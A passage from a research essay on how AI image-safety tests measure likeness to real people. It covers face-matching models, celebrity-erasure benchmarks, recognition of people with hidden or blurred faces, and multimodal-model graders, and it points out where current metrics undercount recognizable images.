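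Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. But the critics also opposed harmless pictures made without consent, which these protections did not address. On July 10 Meta withdrew the tagging feature and conceded in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". The union welcomed the decision, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

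Public Citizen complained that people's faces had become raw material for AI, but a public Instagram account may also hold years of photographs showing someone's haircuts, tattoos, favorite jacket, kitchen and friends. Withdrawing the feature removed a very easy way to collect these photographs, but users can still upload them themselves. Meta advertises that the model can combine people, clothing and environments from many reference images.

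Meta's technical account of Muse Image, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), includes no likeness test. It reports that the model ranked second for both generating images from text and editing them on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their outputs. These rankings don't measure likeness, since people may prefer the better picture whether or not it looks like anyone. Meta also describes an invisible watermark that survives cropping and screenshots. The watermark can show that an image came from Meta's tool, but not whom it depicts.

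### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube looks for likenesses after people upload videos, whichever tool made them. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube developed the system with CAA, opened it to creators in its revenue-sharing program in October 2025, and extended it to all creators aged 18 and over in May 2026. To enroll, a creator submits a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube makes a face template from the selfie video and the creator's own uploads, then scans each new upload to the site once for a match. It does not scan older videos.

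YouTube's deepfake detection tool runs an open search against a gallery of enrolled creators. It looks for a person's likeness, "namely their face", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The tool would therefore not match a generated video of an enrolled singer walking away from the camera, although her fans would recognize her.

YouTube acknowledges that the tool can miss altered videos and flag genuine footage of the enrolled person, but its help page gives no rate for either error. False matches have mattered more since August 2026, when creators became able to turn a match into a claim that blocks the video. The uploader can dispute the claim on several grounds, including that the claimed content does not appear in the video. Those disputes should give YouTube at least a rough count of mistaken claims. Missed videos are much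 harder to count, because YouTube hears about them only if the person finds the video and complains. YouTube tells creators with no matches that this "simply indicates that we haven't detected unauthorized use", which is accurate, but a creator would see the same empty list whether nobody had imitated them or someone had imitated them only from behind.

YouTube added voice to its face-based likeness detection in September 2026 as an extra layer meant to improve match accuracy, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. In December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube could detect AI-simulated singing voices. YouTube could catch a video that shows a singer only from behind if her singing can trigger a match by itself, but not if voice only helps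 to confirm a face match. A silent video of her from behind would get through either way.

Unlike the system cards, YouTube's likeness detection service separates recognizing a person from deciding what to do about the match. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube says that detection does not guarantee removal and that the company protects parody and satire, even of world leaders. A satirical video can therefore count as a correct match and stay online. In OpenAI's recent cards, a single verdict covers both whether a picture shows a real person and whether it breaks a rule.

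These documents from OpenAI, Meta and YouTube do not report how often people or machines can identify a depicted person whose face is hidden. They also do not include recognition tests with judges who know the depicted people, or separate recognition results for private individuals. OpenAI could supply some of this information by marking which of its existing adversarial test images show a real person and whether that person's face is visible.

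## Tests of face matching as a measure of likeness

Companies publish little about how well their systems recognize people, but researchers have tested face-matching software many times, recently on whole heads, masked faces and generated images of celebrities. Many of the failures in these tests occur before the software computes a score.

### From picture to score

Face-matching software starts with a face detector, a model that draws a box around each face in a picture. Detectors can often detect a face in profile, but not one turned away from the camera. If a picture of the singer from behind also shows the crowd, the detector may box the face of a fan in the front row, and the software will then score the wrong person.

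The software next aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture until they sit at standard positions. A profile view hides one eye and one corner of the mouth, and a surgical mask hides the nose and mouth. The software has to estimate the missing positions, and a bad estimate leaves the face tilted or the wrong size.

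It then crops the picture tightly around the face. ArcFace, the network Rubab and colleagues used, usually takes a square of 112 by 112 pixels that leaves out most of the hair and all of the neck and shoulders. Even if the singer turns her head far enough for the detector to find her face, her braid has almost no effect on the score.

The network converts this crop into an embedding, and the way it learns to do so explains much of its later behavior. During training, ArcFace sorts photographs of many thousands of people by identity. It keeps one direction in the embedding space for each of them, and θ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and one of these directions. Training tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

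L = −log [ exp(s · cos(θ_own + m)) / ( exp(s · cos(θ_own + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ_other) ) ]

Here θ_own is the angle to the right person's direction, the sum runs over everyone else in the training set, and s is a fixed scaling number. The angular margin m, usually 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), makes the task harder. Suppose a photograph lies 60 degrees from the right person's direction and 70 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the network would already match it correctly. With the margin, training treats the 60 degrees as 89, so the wrong person appears closer, and the network has to move the photograph closer to the right person. After millions of such corrections, photographs of one person form a tight cluster with a gap around it.

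AdaFace, a later network, adjusts the margin according to the quality of each photograph, which it estimates from the length of the embedding before rescaling. This keeps training from overemphasizing pictures that are too blurred to recognize.

To cluster photographs of the same person tightly, a face-matching network has to ignore whatever changes between them, such as haircut, makeup or age. This is useful at a passport gate, where a traveler may have changed her hair since her photograph was taken, but less useful for measuring likeness, because a haircut can be what makes someone recognizable.

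The network also returns an embedding for any crop, including one that is mostly scarf. The software compares that embedding with the stored one and applies the same threshold as for a clear portrait. A covered face can therefore get the same low score as a stranger's face. The software records when it finds no face, but not when too little of a face is visible for a meaningful comparison.

### Whole heads instead of cropped faces

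Widening the crop to include the hair sharply reduced the performance of networks trained on aligned faces. *Head Similarity* (Wang, Xiao and Liao, 2026) tested such networks on images from VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of people speaking, and measured the verification rate, the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts. At a false accept rate of 0.001, AdaFace's verification rate was 0.914 on aligned faces and 0.078 on whole heads. ArcFace's fell from 0.870 to 0.025.

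The faces were still visible in these pictures, so the figures do not measure recognition of hidden faces. The pictures included more hair and background than the tight crops on which the networks had been trained. Wang and colleagues then trained a version of AdaFace on whole heads to reproduce the embedding that the original gave to the matching face crop. Its verification rate was 0.912, almost exactly the original's rate on aligned faces.

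The unadapted AdaFace could still distinguish people to some extent. A random same-person pair scored higher than a random different-person pair about 92% of the time, and at a false accept rate of 0.01 the network accepted 55% of the true pairs. The collapse came from combining an unfamiliar crop with a strict threshold. In a safety evaluation, a badly cropped batch of images would produce almost no matches, which evaluators could mistake for evidence that the images don't resemble real people.

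The second collection, HeadSim-Head, was built from long videos to study heads from all sides. Software cut the videos into shots, followed each head through its shot, and kept only sequences in which the face was visible in at least 20% of the frames and hidden in at least 10%. It then grouped the sequences by person, using the frame with the clearest face in each. A picture of the back of a head could get a reliable label because the same sequence also showed the person's face.

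The collection has 48,760 images of 918 people, 187 of whom are reserved for testing. About 38% of the images are frontal, 53% are profiles and 9% show the back of the head. Each person appears in about eight "appearance states", periods with the same hairstyle, makeup and accessories. Wang and colleagues wanted a score that is highest for the same person in the same state, lower for the same person in another state, and lowest for different people. The software treated each video sequence as one state, which the team acknowledges is only an approximation.

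The team also tested TransReID, a model built for person re-identification. All rates below are for whole heads at a false accept rate of 0.001.

| Model | Identity (VoxCeleb2) | Identity and appearance (HeadSim-Head) |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.025 | 0.266 |
| AdaFace | 0.078 | 0.326 |
| AdaFace adapted to whole heads | 0.912 | 0.349 |
| TransReID | 0.025 | 0.749 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 0.826 | 0.862 |

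TransReID was nearly useless at identifying speakers, but it did more than twice as well as the adapted AdaFace when hairstyle and accessories counted. Wang and colleagues explain that re-identification models rely on general appearance, such as clothing. The background may also have helped, since images from one video sequence usually share it. The team replaced the backgrounds when training its own model so that it wouldn't rely on them.

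The adapted AdaFace could probably recognize the singer after she cut off her braid, if her face was visible. An appearance model could link two pictures of her from the same concert but fail to match them to one taken the next week. A tester who wants to know whether a generated picture could be linked to a folder of recent photographs needs something closer to an appearance model.

The paper gives no separate HeadSim-Head results for each pose, so we can't tell how well any of these models handles the back of a head. If the test pairs were random and had the same mix of poses as the whole collection, about 17% would include at least one back view. The team's own model missed 13.8% of the true pairs, so it could have missed most of the pairs with a back view and still scored 0.862. That score is itself a little uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives 0.962 for what seems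 to be the same design.

Wang and colleagues also show generated heads for which AdaFace gave the higher score to the picture that a human would see as less similar. These few chosen examples don't show how often this happens, but they show that the problem also occurs with synthetic images.

### Filling in a covered face

Another apparent way to identify someone whose face is covered is to have generative AI draw the hidden part and then match the result. In January 2026, after a masked US immigration agent killed a civilian in Minnesota, social media users shared a picture of the agent that the AI model Grok had altered to remove the mask. A reverse image search on that picture led people to Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting.

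Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, measured how closely AI reconstructions of partly covered faces match the real faces. They deleted the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to return the full face. Grok completed 80 of the portraits. They also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to remove real COVID masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They used ArcFace to score the similarity between each reconstructed face and the real one.

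Three sets of real photographs provided a scale for comparison. One had pairs showing the same person, and another had pairs of different people of the same gender and race. The third had 63 pairs of celebrities and their famous lookalikes from a *People* magazine article.

| Pair compared | Average ArcFace score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two photographs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Half face completed by Gemini, with the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
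| Half face completed by Grok, with the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, with official portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, with official portrait | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Half face completed by ChatGPT, with the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Different people | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Cooper and Farid conclude that these tools can't support identification, because every set of reconstructions scored well below pairs of photographs of the same person. But the reconstructions still scored far above pairs of strangers. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.30 would accept about 66% of ChatGPT's half-face completions and 99% of Gemini's. Some of this similarity is an artifact of the design, since the upper half of each portrait came from the same photograph that ArcFace compared it with. The test on senators is fairer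 because the two photographs of each senator differed in pose and lighting, and sometimes in facial hair. The paper gives no scores for the masked photographs before reconstruction, so it is hard to know how much the AI added to the likeness already visible in the eyes and forehead.

Unmasking results vary widely from one attempt to the next, which is the strongest evidence against relying on the method. ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. At a threshold of 0.40, the same photograph would sometimes match and sometimes not. The two models also differed in which senators were easy to unmask, since the scores from one explained only 18% of the variation in the other's scores. For both models, reconstructions of women's faces scored lower on average than those of men's faces.

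The lookalikes matter more for testing image generators. An editor chose these pairs because people see a resemblance, but ArcFace scored them only slightly higher than pairs of strangers. That is correct for face matching, since they are different people. But a generated picture that resembles a celebrity about as much as a famous lookalike would also score around 0.15, and the test would record no match, no matter how many viewers named the celebrity.

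Scores also depend on the photographs. Cooper and Farid used clear frontal portraits, and their same-person pairs averaged 0.71. Rubab and colleagues used the same network on celebrity photographs, and their same-person pairs averaged 0.49. A threshold of 0.60 would accept nearly all of Cooper and Farid's same-person pairs and reject most of Rubab's, so a tester who sets the threshold on portraits and applies it to concert scenes will miss many people whose faces are clearly visible.

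### Celebrities that a model is meant to forget

Researchers also use face matching to check whether concept erasure, which alters a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen subject, has removed a celebrity. The result depends heavily on the measurement because the aim is a low score, which a model can get in several ways.

A common benchmark comes from MACE, an erasure method that Lu and colleagues published in 2024. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) use it in *TEA* to test their method, which retrains only the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. The training makes prompts about an erased celebrity hard to distinguish from similar prompts without that celebrity. They erased one, five or ten people from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each time generating 250 images from prompts naming the erased people and 2,500 from prompts naming 100 other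 celebrities.

The GIPHY Celebrity Detector then judges the images. This is an open-source program from the GIF library GIPHY that finds faces and assigns them names from a fixed list of famous people. Its accuracy is the share of images for which its top guess is the person named in the prompt. The benchmark combines the accuracy on erased people, A_e, with the accuracy on the others, A_s:

H = 2 · (1 − A_e) · A_s / ((1 − A_e) + A_s)

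H is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. A method that left 1% of the erased celebrities recognizable and 82.6% of the others would get an H of about 0.90. With ten people erased, the TEA method left under 1% recognizable. Its accuracy on the other celebrities was 82.6%, compared with 89.8% for the unaltered model.

Farashah and colleagues point out a flaw in A_e. An image without a detected face counts as not recognized, so a method can lower A_e by producing pictures with no face. To expose this, they report how often the detector found a face in each method's images of erased celebrities.

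| Erasure method | Images with a detected face |
|---|---|
| UCE and GLoCE | above 98% in every setting |
| TEA | at least 96.8% in every setting |
| SAFREE | 90.0 to 94.0% |
| DES | 75.2% with ten people erased |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% with one person erased, 82.8% with five |
| ESD | 66.0 to 73.6% |

Between 66 and 85 of ESD's 250 images in each setting had no detectable face. Even if ESD had not changed how the celebrities looked in the remaining images, its erasure score, where lower is better, could not have exceeded 73.6% in any setting. A model that stopped drawing faces altogether would lose accuracy on the 100 other celebrities, but one that stopped only when the prompt named an erased person would not.

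Farashah and colleagues worry that such a method has not really learned to replace the person. The faceless images also differ in ways that matter for likeness. One may show an empty street, which is harmless, while another shows the celebrity's hair and coat from behind. The share of images with a face doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The same group also applies this formula in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026), to scenes in which the erased person appears beside someone the model should still be able to draw. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, use the GIPHY detector for the opposite purpose. After removing sexual content from a model, they generated 2,750 images of 110 celebrities to confirm that it could still draw people. In their test a missing face counts against the model, as in benchmarks of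 faithful portraits.

### How large the error can be

Suppose a tester asks an altered model for 1,000 pictures of the singer. The software finds no face in 400 of them, scores the other 600, and finds 6 matches. The tester divides 6 by 1,000 and reports that 0.6% of the pictures show her, counting the 400 unscored pictures as if they did not.

Now suppose her friends and relatives look through the 400 faceless pictures and recognize her in 30% of them, or 120 pictures. If the software was right about the 600 faces, the true rate is

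(6 + 0.30 × 400) / 1,000 = 126 / 1,000 = 12.6%

This is 21 times the reported figure. Dividing by the 600 pictures with faces gives 1.0%, which is accurate for those pictures but doesn't cover the faceless ones. Without the friends, the tester could conclude only that the rate is between 0.6%, if none of the faceless pictures is recognizable, and 40.6%, if all of them are.

The error can also reverse a comparison between models. Another model might always show the singer's face and produce 20 matches in 1,000 pictures, a rate of 2%. It would look worse on the benchmark, with a match rate more than three times the first model's. But the first model is worse if her friends recognize her in more than 14 (3.5%) of its 400 faceless pictures. OpenAI's face-first test of DALL·E 3 is susceptible to the same error.

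### Scores that do not need a face

Some researchers compare whole pictures instead of faces, often with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In erasure studies, the CLIP image score usually measures how similar the altered model's picture is to the one the original model would have made. It can be computed for every picture, so none are left out. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports this score alongside one from a multimodal model for several methods that erased ten celebrities at once. Lower is better for both scores.

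| Erasure method | CLIP image score | Multimodal-model score |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 60.59 | 4.48 |
| AGE | 60.68 | 18.84 |
| AP | 61.14 | 13.55 |

The three methods have almost the same CLIP score, but AGE scores more than four times as high as UCE with the multimodal model. The disagreement isn't surprising, because CLIP's whole-picture similarity mixes the person with their surroundings. If the image generator replaced the singer with another woman under the same stage lights, the CLIP score could still be high. It might be much lower for a picture of the real singer in a supermarket. The image score also doesn't use CLIP's ability to identify celebrities, because it involves no list of names.

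The multimodal score comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that compares each generated picture with a reference photograph and returns a whole number from 0 to 4. Pham and colleagues instruct it to consider body shape, posture, hair color, and clothing color and texture, and to treat the face as "the most decisive factor". A 2 means an ambiguous resemblance, for instance in hairstyle or the outline of the face, and a 4 means the person is unmistakable. This is the only erasure score so far that could count the singer's braid toward her likeness when her face is hidden. If the model follows its instructions, though, it should rarely score a picture without a face above 2.

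The published averages are hard to interpret as recognition rates because results that mean very different things for a safety test can have the same average. Pham and colleagues convert the scores to percentages, so a 1 becomes 25% and a 4 becomes 100%. UCE's 4.48% could mean that about one picture in 22 clearly shows the celebrity and the rest show strangers. It could also mean that about 18% of the pictures scored 1, which the instructions define as almost certainly not the same person.

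Their prompts also did not test hidden faces systematically. Three of the eight prompt levels vary the framing, from close-up to half-body to full-body, and the examples given ask for a fully visible face, someone looking at the camera, or someone facing forward. They could easily have added a back view.

Their tests on the video game character Mario suggest what such an addition might reveal. Mario is not a person, but people know him by his clothes as much as by his face. After UCE had erased him, pictures from prompts that named him in action scored 1.25% for resemblance. Pictures from prompts that described him without naming him, such as one for a short plumber with a red hat, a mustache and blue overalls, scored 77.25%. UCE had mostly cut the link between the name and the picture, but describing the costume could still produce his likeness. Another method, ACE, scored only 1.38% on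 the unnamed prompts, so erasure does not always have this result.

Replacing a narrow detector with a multimodal judge can change the results a lot. Farashah and colleagues tested for nudity instead of likeness. On one set of prompts, a detector of exposed body parts flagged 67.9% of the images from an unaltered model, whereas a multimodal safety model rated 11.5% of the same images unsafe. Some of the detector's hits on their altered model were bare shoulders on clothed people. The multimodal judge was probably more accurate there, but Hoag and colleagues found that multimodal judges also make mistakes, so a likeness score from one needs to be checked against human judgments.

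### Average similarity and generators that keep a face

Another option is to report the average face-matching score without a threshold. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *T2VUnlearning*, where they erased public figures from three video generators. They compared the generated faces with real photographs of Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth. After erasure, the three models' average ArcFace scores fell from 0.26, 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.09, 0.12 and 0.17, respectively.

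The drop is large in every case, but the starting scores are low. The weakest model's portraits averaged 0.26, so with a threshold of 0.30 many of them would have counted as safe before erasure. Biden's score in the strongest model fell from 0.40 to 0.30 after erasure. A percentage reduction would not show that this is still closer to his real photograph than the weakest model's portrait of him before erasure, which scored 0.24.

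An average also requires a rule for frames without a face. Suppose half the frames of a video show the singer's face with a score of 0.40 and the other half show her from behind. The average is 0.40 if the software skips the frames without a face, but 0.20 if it counts them as zero, which makes the likeness seem weaker.

Developers of generators meant to preserve a person's face use similar scores with the opposite aim. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) evaluates a system that puts one or more people from reference photographs into a new scene. Its benchmark has two photographs of each person, one given to the generator as a reference and the other used as the target. For single-person pictures, the two real photographs score only 0.521 against each other, which is a useful ceiling. InstantID, one of the generators compared, scored 0.734 against the reference and 0.464 against the target, so its pictures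 were closer to the reference than another real photograph of the same person was.

Yuan treats this as a sign of copying. The benchmark's separate copy-paste score runs from about −1 for a picture identical to the target to about 1 for one identical to the reference. InstantID scored 0.337 and AnyPhoto 0.176. A very high face-matching score may therefore mean that a generator has reproduced one photograph, including its angle and expression, and is weaker evidence of how many acquaintances would recognize the person in the result.

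AnyPhoto's training also rewards it directly for matching ArcFace embeddings. In pictures of three or four people, this reward raised the average similarity to the target photographs from 0.215 to 0.424. The pictures may well look more like the people too, but once a developer trains a generator on a face-matching network, scores from that kind of network are no longer an independent check. The risk of a misleading score is greater for erasure, because a model trained to lower the ArcFace score could do so by changing the shape of the singer's jaw while leaving the braid and tattoo untouched.

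Yuan's system uses face crops and deliberately leaves out full-body cues, on the view that the face matters most for identity. That is probably right for a portrait. Researchers can measure how much of a likeness remains without the face by hiding the head in real photographs and counting how often the person can still be identified.

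## Experiments on photographs with the head hidden

In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh, Benenson and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany covered the heads of people in photographs and measured how often software could still name them. They imagined a social media site where only some photographs of a user carry name tags. Their software learned from the tagged photographs and then had to name the person in an untagged one. The methods are now old, but the results still show how much recognition depends on clothes and setting.

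### Photo albums with names attached

The photographs came from PIPA (People In Photo Albums), a collection of 37,107 photographs from personal Flickr albums, with labels for 2,356 people. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015), an earlier paper from the same group, describes PIPA as the first dataset the group knew of that identifies people seen from behind. Annotators drew a box around each head and estimated its position when it was partly out of view. Most earlier systems had relied heavily on faces, and *Zoom-RNN* (2018) reports that PIPA became a popular benchmark for recognizing people in more varied pictures.

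Oh and colleagues divided each person's appearances into two halves of about ten. They tagged one half with names, and the software had to name the person in every picture in the other half. In the "within events" setting, tagged and untagged pictures could come from the same wedding or vacation, so people often wore the same clothes in front of the same scenery. In the "across events" setting, the two halves came from different days.

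The software always received the position of the head, so it never failed for lack of a detected face. It also always answered with a name from the gallery, so the accuracy figures are rank-1 accuracies under closed retrieval. They don't show how often the software would wrongly name someone who isn't in the gallery.

### Naming one photograph at a time

The software used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to compute 17 sets of 4,096 numbers from regions around the head box, covering the head, the body and the whole scene. For each person, a simple classifier trained on their tagged pictures converted all 69,632 numbers into a probability that the picture showed that person. The software then chose the person with the highest probability.

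The group hid heads with a blur resembling YouTube's face-blurring tool, a black box or a white box. They also retrained the networks on pictures with the same kind of covering, which helped most with blur. These are the accuracies of the retrained software on PIPA's validation set, the photographs reserved for developing the system:

| Head | Within events | Across events |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
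| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Whited out | 79.6% | 13.7% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.04% | 4.65% |

Within events, blacking out the head lowered the software's accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, and it was still nearly 80 times as accurate as the guessing baseline. Across events, accuracy fell sharply, to only about three times the baseline, even though the software had 65 people to choose from instead of 366. Having fewer people to choose from also made the baseline higher.

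We can't tell from the 80.9% how much the software relied on the person and how much on the surroundings. It could have used someone's shoulders, their shirt or the beach behind them, all of which would often be the same in two pictures from one vacation. This doesn't matter much for a privacy study, since the person is exposed either way, but it matters for likeness, because a picture that software can link to someone only by the beach is a poor candidate for a likeness of that person.

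Across events, where the clothes had changed, more tagged pictures helped much less when the head was hidden. Going from an average of 1.25 tagged pictures per person to 10 raised accuracy from 34.9% to 47.4% with visible heads, but only from 11.4% to 14.7% with blacked-out heads. Within events, an average of 1.25 tagged pictures per person was enough for the software to name 57.3% of people correctly with the head blacked out.

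### Naming a whole album together

People often post several pictures from the same occasion, and a picture with a visible face can help to identify someone in another picture where the face is hidden. To use this, Oh and colleagues trained another network to estimate the probability that two pictures show the same person, based on features of the head and body. They then chose names for all the pictures together. If X_i is a picture and Y_i the name proposed for it, the software looked for the set of names that maximized

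(1/|V|) Σ φ(Y_i | X_i) + (α/|E|) Σ 1[Y_i = Y_j] ψ(X_i, X_j)

Here φ is the probability from the single-picture software, and ψ is the probability that two pictures match. 1[Y_i = Y_j] equals 1 when two pictures receive the same name and 0 otherwise, so a pair adds to the total only if its pictures share a name. V is the set of pictures, E is the set of compared pairs, and α sets how much the matches count.

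Suppose two pictures come from the same concert. In picture A the singer's face is visible, and the single-picture software gives her 0.9 and her drummer 0.1. In picture B a black box covers the head, and the software gives the singer 0.3 and the drummer 0.4, so it would name the drummer from this picture alone. The match probability between the pictures is 0.8. If we leave out the averaging and set α to 1, the four ways of naming the people in the two pictures score as follows.

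| Name for A | Name for B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Singer | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Singer | Drummer | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| Drummer | Drummer | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Drummer | Singer | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |

The best total names the singer in both pictures, which corrects the mistake in B.

Bad matches can spread errors in the same way. When the software used every match within an album, within-event accuracy with visible heads fell from 91.5% to 67.3%. The group therefore kept only pairs with a match probability of at least 0.5, which brought accuracy back to 91.8%.

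The method helped most when only the picture in question had a hidden head, raising accuracy across events on the validation set from 14.7% to 39.2%. When black boxes covered every head, it reached only 17.8%. Even when the researchers supplied perfect information about which pictures showed the same person, accuracy with every head covered was only 19.9%, because there was too little evidence to match each group of pictures to the right name.

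These are the results for joint naming on the test set, which has different people from the validation set:

| Heads | Within events | Across events |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blurred | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 0.78% | 1.97% |

Changing the day reduced accuracy more than covering every head did. The software was right 51.1% of the time when heads were visible but the photographs came from different days, compared with 71.3% when heads were blacked out but the photographs came from the same event. Oh and colleagues concluded that having no tagged pictures from an event would protect users better than blacking out their heads in all the pictures from it.

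### When a generated picture copies the clothes

A generated image can resemble either setting. If a user uploads a photograph of the singer on stage and asks for a picture of her walking away, the result may well keep her jacket and the stage lights. A tester with the original photograph can then compare the clothes as well as the body, as in the within-events setting. If the user asks for her in a raincoat at a supermarket, only her build, posture and perhaps her braid remain, as in the across-events setting. A generator that reproduces a memorized shop photograph, as in the experiments by Yarkoni and colleagues, may keep the original clothes and pose.

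The result of a test therefore depends on how often its pictures copy the clothes. If the accuracies for blacked-out heads carried over to generated pictures, a test set would give a recognition rate of about 67% if 90% of its pictures kept the clothes and setting, and about 29% if only 10% did, even with the same generator and software. A developer could lower the published rate by writing more prompts with new outfits.

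The figures won't carry over exactly to synthetic images. A black box over the head hides short hair and the shape of the skull, which a picture from behind would show, so these results may understate how recognizable someone is from behind. But a generator may get the person's build wrong, which would make them harder to recognize. Recognition software has also improved since 2016. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes methods that train a recognizer to ignore clothing or to use cues that stay the same when clothes change, such as gait and body shape. These methods should narrow the gap between the two settings.

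The album results also suggest a problem for safety tests that score each picture separately. A user might generate ten pictures of the singer at the same imaginary party and post them together, with her face visible in only one. That picture could identify her in the other nine, as picture A did for picture B. Across events on the test set, accuracy for a blacked-out head was 35.0% when the person's other pictures showed their head and 23.9% when they didn't.

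### Blurred, pixelated and replaced faces

Blur protected people less than a black box in every test by Oh and colleagues, because a blurred head still contains some information. Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, measured how much of this information a recognizer can learn to use. They obscured face photographs of 530 people in eight ways and trained recognition networks on clear faces only, on clear faces plus faces obscured in different ways from the test pictures, or on clear faces plus faces obscured in the same way as the test pictures. Random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time.

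One network's accuracy on the heaviest blur tested was 0.7% when it was trained only on clear faces, 15.2% when it was also trained on other kinds of obscured face, and 81.1% when it was trained on the same blur. Its best accuracy on clear faces was 88.6%. The blur removed the detail that a standard recognizer uses but left most of the differences between people, which the retrained network learned to use. Heavy pixelation hid identity better, but retraining still raised accuracy from 0.4% to 37.3%.

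A user might generate a clear picture of a local teacher and blur the face before posting it. A face matcher that was never trained on blurred faces would probably return a low score, and a tester could report that the picture was safe. But the score would mainly reflect the matcher's training, so testers should report whether the matcher was trained on similarly obscured faces.

Replacing the face worked much better. Hao and colleagues tried one method that averages ten similar faces and two that generate a new face. Even the networks trained on these replacements identified the original person less than 10% of the time, though still well above 0.2%. The generated faces all had the same age, sex and skin tone, but they kept the positions of the original person's facial landmarks, which may explain some of the remaining identifications.

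These experiments used cropped faces, so a person whose face was replaced could still be recognizable from their body. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of image privacy, describes methods that generate a whole new head to fit the body's pose. This changes the hair as well as the face but leaves the clothes, build and tattoos unchanged.

In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole person. A multimodal model described the person's pose, build and viewing angle, and an image generator drew someone new with randomly chosen clothing colors. On a person re-identification benchmark with 700 test identities, the top-ranked picture showed the right person 62.4% of the time before the replacement and 16.9% afterward. Chance would be around 0.1%, so the new pictures still contained a good deal of identifying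 information. This may be because the system deliberately preserves build and pose to keep the pictures useful.

### General multimodal models and context

Oh and colleagues trained their software on labeled photographs of the people it had to name. A general multimodal model needs no such training because it has already learned about many people and places. It can also read a name badge, recognize a landmark and combine several weak clues. These abilities make it an attractive grader for generated pictures, and companies already use such models to check content. But most studies of what these models infer about people don't measure whether the models can name those people.

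*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested what four models could infer from details such as buildings, signs and the way people stand together. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of 500 street photographs from European cities within half a kilometer of the correct location. Blurring the text that software had detected reduced this only to 37.6%, so the model probably relied mostly on other cues. When the paper's privacy tool, also called VeilLens, edited out the revealing details, the figure fell to 14.6%. The paper also measured an overall privacy-risk score and whether models could tell how two people were related, but not whether models could name anyone.

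A location can help to identify a person even when the head is hidden. If a generated picture shows a man from behind and includes his real front garden, copied from an uploaded photograph, a model that recognizes the street narrows the candidates to a few households. This makes the picture more recognizable, whether or not the man's back looks like his own.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing identification in *MultiPriv*. They created synthetic profiles that linked faces and names to sensitive facts, and tested whether more than 50 models could connect scattered information to the right individual. Of the widely used models, 60% could do this, with up to 80% accuracy. The clues included faces, though, so the result is only weak evidence about whether models can recognize someone without one.

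Other studies measure soft biometrics, traits that narrow down who someone is but usually don't single them out. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) collected 400 pictures of people for a benchmark called BioleakBench. They asked a model for three descriptions of each picture and asked it one direct question about the person's age, gender, race, eye color or weight. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned these traits and how often the model refused to answer the direct question.

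BioleakBench detects traits by searching for keywords, so it counts "brown eyes" as a disclosure without checking the person's eye color. This may explain why blurring the pictures reduced mentions of the traits by only 1.5% for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and pixelating them by only 0.8%. The model could have been guessing, though age and gender may still have been visible. An unwanted guess about someone's race is a problem for a privacy study even if it is wrong, but a likeness grader needs correct information, because a wrong guess about build would point it to the wrong person.

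### Matching people who have no famous name

A grader can also compare a generated picture with a reference photograph, as the model in Pham and colleagues' erasure tests did. This should work for private people too, since the grader doesn't need to know anyone's name. But in *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that multimodal models match famous faces much better than unknown ones.

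In one experiment, models saw a face and had to pick which of four other faces belonged to the same person. Some faces belonged to celebrities the models could recognize, and the rest to invented people. All the pictures came from the same image generator, so differences in image style could not explain the results. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, was right 83.9% of the time for celebrities and 65.7% for invented people. A smaller version scored 77.1% and 41.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

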